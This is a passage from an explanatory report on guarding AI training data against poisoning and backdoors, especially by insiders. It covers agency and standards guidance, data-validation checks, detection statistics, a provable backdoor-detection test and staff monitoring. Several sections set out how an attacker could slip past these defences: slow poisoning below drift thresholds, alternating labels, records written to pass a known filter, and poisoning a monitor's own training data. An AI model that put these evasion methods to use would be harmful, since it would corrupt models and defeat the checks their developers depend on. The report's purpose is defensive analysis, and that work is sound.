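The March 2026 document revises earlier Australian guidance. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian cyber agency, lists partners from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand and the UK, with the NSA representing the US. These agencies advise organisations to hold outside data on an isolated system, test it automatically and move it to internal storage only after it passes. They also describe reliable tracking of a dataset's whole history as still under development, ten months after the six agencies recommended a signed provenance database.

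NCSC-NZ and its partners also write that the 2025 guidance confirmed that "adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data". The 2025 guidance states that malicious actors use data poisoning, but it identifies no incident, and its detailed evidence comes from a feasibility study by Carlini and colleagues. Readers who see the claim in both official documents may count it as two pieces of evidence.

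The European standards body ETSI sets firmer rules in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which uses "shall" where the agencies mostly advise. Developers must keep an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts, separate their development environments, and apply least privilege in them. For public training data, they should record at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. ETSI explains that people are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", and that these records would let a developer check whether a reported attack reached its data. Keeping them is one of the few measures that help with an unwitting contributor. ETSI also recommends logging changes to system prompts, which would have been relevant to the unauthorised change at xAI.

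The standard doesn't mention insiders or two-person approval. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it, but European standards are normally voluntary for companies unless a law or a contract requires them.

NIST is slowly adapting its catalogue to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline from January, applies least privilege to training pipelines and AI agents. It suggests giving each pipeline an identity that no other program shares and access only to specific datasets. This would suit a cleaning script that can currently write to the whole store. The outline's unfinished list of controls includes provenance and restrictions on who can make changes, but not two-person approval or separation of duties. NIST assumes that organisations already have its standard controls for moderate-risk systems, so a control's absence from the list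 doesn't mean NIST considers it unnecessary.

NIST planned to publish the first full drafts by the end of June 2026 and the final versions in 2027. On 20 October, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only a concept paper and the January outline. The new name follows an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in US government usage. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of a broader document on cybersecurity and AI, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025).

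A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* describes a May 2026 guide for organisations that build or use AI agents. The guide concerns the security of the agents, not of training data.

### From advice to obligation

US defence contractors may soon have to follow binding security rules for AI. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence law, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires, including the data used to develop them. The framework must cover insider threats, data poisoning and tampering. The Pentagon must then make contractors comply, with the strictest rules for the most capable systems. According to *CMMC for AI?*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the requirements will become part of the Pentagon's procurement rules and its certification scheme for contractors.

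A law passed by the US Congress lists insider threats under the workforce and data poisoning under the supply chain. If separate teams write the two parts, both may overlook an employee who poisons data. The law also tells the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against how much it slows AI development. Two-person approval for every revision could be one of the first measures dropped, because people notice the delays every day but don't see the attacks it prevents.

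There seems to be no public count of organisations that have adopted the 2025 guidance. AWS tells its customers to record who changed training data, what they changed and when, which closely matches the agencies' advice. But these are long-standing security practices, so the resemblance doesn't show that the agencies influenced AWS, and AWS's customers may not follow its advice. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a company follows the guidance, because it can publish a policy that requires signatures and still start training when one is missing. An auditor could get better evidence by altering one record without signing the change and then trying to start a training run.

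## Continuous data validation and the cost of detection

A signature shows who approved a record, but not whether the record is sound. To check that, companies use data validation, which automatically tests whether incoming data has the expected form and statistics. Engineers built these tests mainly to catch accidental errors. Someone who adds a few poisoned records a week can stay far below the alarm threshold, and tests sensitive enough to detect such small changes produce many false alarms.

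### Google's validation system

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google checks data before training models on it. A training program usually keeps running when its data is wrong, so nobody notices. In one of the paper's examples, an engineer introduces a bug while reorganising code, and one column of the data then takes the value −1 whenever a lookup fails. Nothing crashes, because −1 is a valid integer. The model makes worse predictions for the affected users, the company saves those users' data, and the next model trains on the same error.

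Google's software compares each new batch of data with a schema, a written description of what the data should look like. For the dog and parrot classifier, the schema might require every record to have one picture and one label, and every label to be either "dog" or "parrot". The software drafts a schema from existing data and engineers correct it. When a batch breaks a rule, an engineer either repairs the data or changes the schema, for instance because the company has started to collect pictures of cats. Anyone who can approve schema changes can therefore make the software accept a bad value permanently.

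Some errors don't break any rule. If a faulty crawler stops finding parrots, every record it collects may still be valid. The software therefore also compares the make-up of two sets of data. If category *i* has a share *p*ᵢ of the old data and *q*ᵢ of the new, the measure is

*d* = max |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

which is the largest change in any category's share. If parrots fall from 50% of the pictures to 42% and dogs rise from 50% to 58%, *d* is 0.08. Engineers find this measure easy to set a limit for, and they can start their investigation with the category that changed most.

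By 2019, hundreds of product teams at Google were using the software to check several petabytes of data a day. The teams reportedly found errors early, built better models and spent less time on debugging. These benefits come from catching mistakes like the −1 bug, so they are not evidence that the software can catch an attacker.

False alarms are a nuisance even when data validation looks only for accidental errors. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that improved precision, the fraction of alarms that point to a real problem, by a factor of 2.1 on average in a case study at a large technology company. If one in five alarms had been genuine before this improvement, most would still be false after it.

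### 250 records among a million

Suppose the classifier company has a million pictures and an insider adds 250 pictures of stickered dogs labelled "parrot". Even if all 250 fall into one category, they raise its share of the dataset by at most 250/1,000,250, or about 0.00025. An alarm with an illustrative threshold of 0.01 would go off only if the insider added more than 10,000 records.

Checking each week's pictures separately helps only if the insider adds many at once. If 20,000 new pictures arrive every week, adding 250 to a rare category in one week would raise its share of that week's data by about 0.012 and trigger the alarm. Adding five a week for 50 weeks would raise the category's weekly share by only about 0.00025.

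The company also cannot simply lower the threshold. If half of the pictures show parrots, the parrot share typically changes by about 0.005 from week to week by chance alone. An alarm set to detect a weekly change of 0.01 would go off by chance roughly twice a year. One set at 0.00025 would go off in about 24 weeks out of 25, and the engineers would soon ignore it.

The measure also misses growth in small categories. If the dataset has 500 pictures of macaws, adding 250 more would increase that category by half but change its share of the dataset by only 0.00025. A check on relative growth would detect this, but a large dataset may have thousands of rare categories, and many of them will double or halve in an ordinary week, triggering false alarms. Neither check could detect the yellow sticker unless somebody had already decided to count stickers.

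### Gradual drift or an attack

Data also changes for innocent reasons, such as people buying new cameras that take different-looking photographs. Engineers call this data drift. According to 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners, drift is the more likely cause when a model's inputs or performance change slowly, and poisoning is more likely when they change abruptly and dramatically.

The rule is reasonable for crude attacks, such as swapping thousands of labels overnight. But the agencies' own examples of drift include an upstream system that switches from miles to kilometres, an abrupt change that would lead an engineer following the rule to suspect an attack.

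The rule can also mistake an attack for drift. If an insider adds five pictures of stickered dogs a week, the change is slow, so the rule points to drift. In practice the engineer would probably never get to apply the rule, because a backdoored model is about as accurate on ordinary pictures as a clean one. The agencies say only that each cause is "more likely", so they don't present the rule as a test, but it would still be a mistake to close an investigation because a change was gradual.

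Security researchers have for years studied slow poisoning of detectors that learn what normal network traffic looks like. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examines attackers who add junk traffic while the detector is learning, so that a later attack seems normal, and presents a defence. In the group's experiments with gradual poisoning, known as a boiling-frog attack, an attacker who increased the traffic by 5% a week had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks.

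Slow poisoning doesn't always work. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested it on autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal signals and raise an alarm when their copy differs too much from the original. With an alarm threshold of 0.2, the attacker could train the detector to accept false signals up to 0.4 in size. Larger false signals set off an alarm before the poisoning was complete. For false signals at one position in the wave, neither of the two poisoning methods could hide an attack of any significant size.

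Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, gradually corrupted the sensor readings of four simulated robots and measured when a monitor detected it. In each case, the monitor quickly detected drift above a sharp threshold and treated slower drift as normal variation. It never detected errors that rose and fell regularly, however large, because they cancelled out. An insider could imitate this by adding poisoned examples labelled "dog" one week and "parrot" the next, which would keep the shares of both labels steady.

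In the signals these studies examine, an attack must eventually become large to be useful, which gives a detector a chance to find it. A backdoor that needs 250 records can stay small, so the detectors' resistance to slow poisoning is little reason to expect them to catch it.

A fixed reference helps detect attacks that need a large share of the data. If an insider moved one category's share by 0.002 a week, comparing each week with the one before would never trigger an alarm set at 0.01, but comparing each week with an old, approved version would trigger it in the fifth week. Natural drift will sometimes trigger the same alarm, and then somebody has to find the cause.

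The source of a change is more useful than its speed for telling natural drift from poisoning. Isaac and Reno (2023), in *AI Product Security*, a guide from the telecoms company Ericsson, recommend watching the share of records in each class but warn that this may not distinguish the two. They add that unusual records that consistently come from a few participants could indicate an attack. New cameras change the pictures from hundreds of contributors, whereas an insider's records may all come through one account. The company needs reliable logs of who added each record to make this comparison.

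### What an audit or a filter finds

A company can also have people read some of the records. If *k* of *N* records are poisoned and reviewers read *m* of them at random, the chance that they see at least one is about

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*m*

If 250 records in a million are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has a 22% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 10,000 has a 92% chance. At an assumed 30 seconds a record, reading these samples takes about eight hours and 83 hours, respectively. Finding one poisoned record may be enough, because investigators can use the log to find everything else the same account added.

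Spreading the audit out takes reviewers no more time and catches some attacks before they are complete. Suppose the insider adds five records a week and reviewers read 200 of each week's 20,000 new pictures, which takes them an hour and 40 minutes. After 50 weeks they have read 10,000 records, with the same 92% chance of having seen a poisoned one. But they already have an even chance of having seen one by week 14, when only 70 poisoned records are in the dataset.

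These figures assume that reviewers recognise every poisoned record they check. If half of the poisoned records look normal, the chance of detection falls from 22% to 12% for the smaller audit and from 92% to just over 70% for the larger one. If the insider uses clean-label images, which are correctly labelled, the chance may be close to zero.

An automatic filter can examine every record. Suppose it catches 90% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It would then flag 225 of the 250 poisoned pictures and about 10,000 clean ones, so only about one in 45 flagged pictures would be poisoned. The table compares this filter with random audits.

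| Check on a million records, 250 of them poisoned | Hours of reading | Poisoned records found | Clean records lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of 1,000 | 8 | 0.25 on average | None |
| Random audit of 10,000 | 83 | 2.5 on average | None |
| Filter; delete everything flagged | None | 225 | About 10,000 |
| Filter; people read everything flagged | 85 | Up to 225 | None, if reviewers are right |
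| Same filter, after an insider has learned to evade it | 83 | None | None, if reviewers are right |

Deleting every flagged record removes only 1% of the company's good data, but filters tend to flag unusual records, so the good data lost may be mostly images of rare breeds or images taken from odd angles. Having reviewers read the flagged records avoids this. It takes about as long as the larger random audit but finds 90 times as many poisoned records, if the reviewers recognise them.

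The filter leaves 25 poisoned records. Even 100 were too few for the attack to work in Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiments, so an attack of that kind would very probably fail. But some clean-label attacks on image classifiers needed only 20 altered images, or even one, so a company can't assume 25 is safe without knowing which attack it faces.

An attacker could plant 2,500 records to get 250 past the filter, but this would make the attack much easier to discover. A random audit of 1,000 records, taken before filtering, would have a 92% chance of including at least one poisoned record. The filter would also flag the other 2,250 poisoned records, and a reviewer who keeps seeing yellow stickers in them may become suspicious.

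An insider who has read the filter needs to plant only 250 records, all written to pass it. The filter still flags about 10,000 clean records, so it appears to be working normally. The small audit's chance of success is back to 22%. Random audits have an advantage because the insider can't predict which records the reviewers will read, provided somebody else draws the sample after the records are final. A second filter that the insider can't read would also help, unless it has the same weakness as the first.

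### A proof that effective poisoning is detectable

A better test would work even if the attacker knew exactly how it was designed. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) offer such a test for certain backdoors in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. Their proof holds however much computing power the attacker has. They also point out that standard security practices don't fully protect against insiders or people using a developer's stolen credentials.

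The method begins with a score for how odd a picture and a label look together, given a dataset. In the experiments, this score comes from a neural network trained on the dataset. The *p*-value of a picture *x* with label *y* is the fraction of records that look at least as odd:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = (number of records at least as odd as (*x*, *y*)) / (*n* + 1)

For a chosen threshold *ε*, the prediction set of a picture contains every label whose *p*-value is above *ε*. An ordinary photograph of a dog might have the set {dog}, and a blurred one {dog, parrot}. A theorem guarantees that the set includes the true label with a probability of at least 1 − *ε* if the data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the records would not change their statistics.

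Now suppose the company has a clean dataset and a suspect version of it. With the clean data, a stickered dog has the prediction set {dog}. With the poisoned data, the set is {parrot}. The two sets have no label in common. If the datasets were independent and each was exchangeable, this would happen with a probability of at most

1 − (1 − *ε*)²

or 9.75% when *ε* is 0.05. The test therefore flags any picture whose two sets don't overlap. The main theorem states that an effectively poisoned dataset and its clean original must differ in this way more than independent, exchangeable datasets could.

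Much of the result follows from how Esfandiari and colleagues define "effective". An attack is effective on an image only if the clean data excludes the attacker's label at the chosen threshold and the poisoned data leaves it as the only label. The two sets of labels therefore can't overlap. The theorem formalizes the sensible idea that an attack which changes a model's answers must leave a visible difference between the answers before and after. It doesn't guarantee that the test will find every poisoned record.

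The researchers tested the method with patches added to pictures from two standard collections, CIFAR10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They used 500 clean and 500 poisoned pictures that were not in the models' training data. The table gives results for *ε* = 0.05.

| Dataset | Poison rate | Attack success rate | Poisoned pictures missed | False-positive rate |
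|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 88% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.1% | 99.6% | 2.3% | 0% |

The test caught nearly all of the poisoned pictures when the attack nearly always worked. At the lowest poisoning rate, the attack still succeeded on 69% of CIFAR10 pictures, and the test missed almost half of the poisoned ones. The poisoning rates also can't be compared with a fixed number of poisoned records, because the researchers chose new pictures to poison in every round of training. A rate of one picture per round could expose the model to about 200 different poisoned pictures over 200 rounds.

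They also tried Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that makes the model misclassify one unaltered picture. The attack worked in 35 of 100 trials. The test missed 9% of cases and had a false-positive rate of 3%.

If the 2.4% miss rate and 0.8% false-positive rate for CIFAR10 carried over to the million pictures, the test would miss six of the 250 poisoned ones and flag about 8,000 clean ones. That would be better than the illustrative filter, but people would still have to review or discard thousands of clean pictures.

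The theorem's assumptions matter more than these rates for an insider who adds a few records a week. It covers attackers who put triggers into existing records, and Esfandiari and colleagues say that their definition excludes attacks that add records. They argue that changing existing records is less likely to raise suspicion than suddenly enlarging the dataset. But a pipeline that takes in 20,000 pictures every week is always growing, so five more would not raise suspicion.

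The proof also applies only to classifiers with a fixed list of labels, which excludes a chatbot that writes free text. Data that drifts isn't exchangeable over time, so a company that compared this year's pictures with a clean set from five years ago could lose the guarantee and might get more false alarms. The test also needs data known to be clean, and the researchers don't know the minimum amount. An insider who can alter the clean set can undermine the test without evading it, so the company has to protect those records at least as carefully as the rest, for example by requiring signatures.

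### Before training, after training and in use

The test in the proof requires a model trained on the suspect data, so it can't produce a result as early as a schema check can. The timing of a discovery affects the cost of both repairs and false alarms. The delays in this table are rough estimates for a company that trains a new model every few months.

| When the check takes place | Delay after the poison arrives | Cost of fixing real poison | Cost of a false alarm |
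|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: schema checks, filters and audits | Hours to weeks | Delete the records and check their source | Lose or re-read good data |
| After training, before release: tests of the finished model | Weeks to months | Find the poison and train again | Delay a sound model |
| In use: monitoring of inputs and answers, reports from users | Months or years | Withdraw the model, train again and repair the harm | Interrupt a service that people rely on |

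Early checks are usually good value. Suppose retraining costs $1 million and reviewers earn $50 an hour. Reading everything the illustrative filter flags takes 85 hours, or about $4,250. If this review reliably stopped the attack, it would pay for itself by preventing one retraining in every 235 runs. It would be worse value for a company that retrains cheaply every week, because each review would cost the same but save much less.

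Early checks can't detect hostile code that alters records in memory during training, so later checks are still needed. Tests of the finished model might reveal the damage, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger will probably miss it, as the audits of models with secret loyalties showed.

Monitoring a model in use has a similar weakness, since the model may behave normally until the attacker uses the trigger, and detection may then come too late. In Hong's simulations, a one-legged robot often fell within about 30 steps of the start of the drift, while the detector needed about 50 steps of new readings before it could raise an alarm. The NSA and its partners recommend continuous monitoring in fields such as health care so that staff can find problems before they affect patients. This is realistic for a slow decline in accuracy, but a backdoor might harm the first patient whose scan carries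 the trigger.

### Monitoring staff

A company can look for suspicious people instead of poisoned records, but false alarms are then a bigger problem because so few people are malicious. Suppose that 2,000 employees can change training data and two of them are malicious. A detector that catches 90% of offenders and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people would flag about 22 employees, of whom about 20 would be innocent. If the company ran the same check every month and the errors fell at random, it would have about 240 false alarms in a year. Statisticians call it the base-rate fallacy when people ignore how rare offenders are in judging such alarms.

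Published detectors have often had false-positive rates of 1% or more. *AnyThreat* (2018) lists earlier systems with rates of 0.18% to 4.73% and notes that their developers didn't test them on data designed for insider threats. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) includes a calculation that handling the false alarms from such techniques would require a staff of 147,000 analysts working in four shifts.

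Simulated data can make a detector look better than it is. Yeng and colleagues generated a year of hospital logs in which 343 of 25,151 working days, or 1.4%, included malicious access. That is probably far more than a real hospital would see. The simulated intruders also opened more records than real staff did, which made them easier to spot. Even so, on 585 days staff had broken the usual pattern for a good reason, such as an emergency.

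Three of the study's detectors achieved a precision of 0.998 when sorting malicious days from all others, but this figure can't describe alarms about malicious days alone. The test data contained only 101 malicious days, so a detector that caught all of them and raised one false alarm would have a precision of 0.990, and one with no false alarms would score 1. The 0.998 is probably an average that includes the much easier task of recognising harmless days.

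Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) report a more realistic test in *Facade*, which describes the system Google has used to monitor its staff for insider threats since 2018. They calculate that if a company logs 10 million events a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 alerts a day, far more than a security team could read.

Facade learns which documents, databases and internal sites people with particular jobs and colleagues tend to open. It has few real attacks to learn from, so the engineers create artificial ones by randomly pairing one employee with something that another employee opened. They prove that, under ideal conditions, the trained model ranks events by a quantity called lift. For an action *a* by a person in context *c*, it is

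lift = P(*a*, *c*) / (P(*a*) P(*c*)) = P(*a* | *c*) / P(*a*)

Suppose that opening the parrot dataset accounts for one in 1,000 events across the company but one in ten of the labelling team's events. The lift for a labeller is then 100. If it accounts for one in 100,000 of the accountants' events, the lift for an accountant is 0.01, and Facade gives the event a high suspicion score. Opening a rarely used file isn't suspicious as long as the right people are opening it.

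To test Facade, 15 employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their own work, such as plans for new hardware or AI research. Each day, Facade ranked all staff by suspicion. If analysts had investigated the top ten every day, they would have found three or four of the 15. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that analysts always recognise an attacker. They would have carried out about 140 investigations over the two weeks, at least 136 of them into people who were not among the 15.

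This is an impressive result for a company with more than 100,000 employees, but it comes from a test of people who went looking for secrets. Kantchelian and colleagues state that Facade can't detect harmful actions that look like a person's everyday work, and that Google relies on other defences for those. A labeller adding five false records a week to the usual dataset is an example of such an action. Facade also doesn't distinguish between viewing a file and changing it, so reading the training data and rewriting it would look the same.

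Facade identifies people largely by their meetings, managers and code reviews, so it doesn't cover the accounts that cleaning scripts or AI agents use in data pipelines. To reduce false alarms, it also discards unusual events when several similar colleagues do similar things, which could hide a group acting together.

The monitor itself can learn from bad data. When researchers added up to four copies of the simulated attack, labelled as normal behaviour, to Facade's training data, analysts could still have found part of the attack by checking one event in 100,000. With 256 copies, Facade did worse than chance. An insider who opened a forbidden dataset often enough could make the access look routine, although the first visit would still stand out.

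Alerts are more reliable when the problem is common. *ADR* (2026) describes a company's system for monitoring its AI agents. Analysts judged 34% of the alerts they reviewed to be real threats and 49% to be false positives. The other 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mostly by the company's own security testers. The most frequent real threat was exposed credentials, a common problem. If the analysts had been looking only for employees who poison data, a much smaller share of the alerts would have been real threats.

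Each false alarm about a person does harm that a false alarm about a photograph doesn't. Ten investigations a day come to 3,650 a year, or about one for every 27 people in a workforce of 100,000. Google limits the intrusion by leaving out private meetings, personal accounts and general browsing, and by explaining the method to its staff. It also checks that the system doesn't single out certain categories of employees. Kantchelian and colleagues don't report how employees feel about being watched. Staff who fear an investigation might avoid datasets they have good reason to open, or hide honest mistakes they would otherwise report. In some countries and industries, privacy law may also restrict what a company can collect.

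A company can reduce these burdens by checking the data before questioning anybody. If Facade or a similar system flags an engineer who has changed a dataset, a reviewer can read a sample of the changed records without seeing the engineer's name. A false alarm then takes an hour or two of reading and adds nothing to anyone's file. A clean sample doesn't prove that the engineer is honest, particularly if the data could be poisoned in a way reviewers can't recognise.
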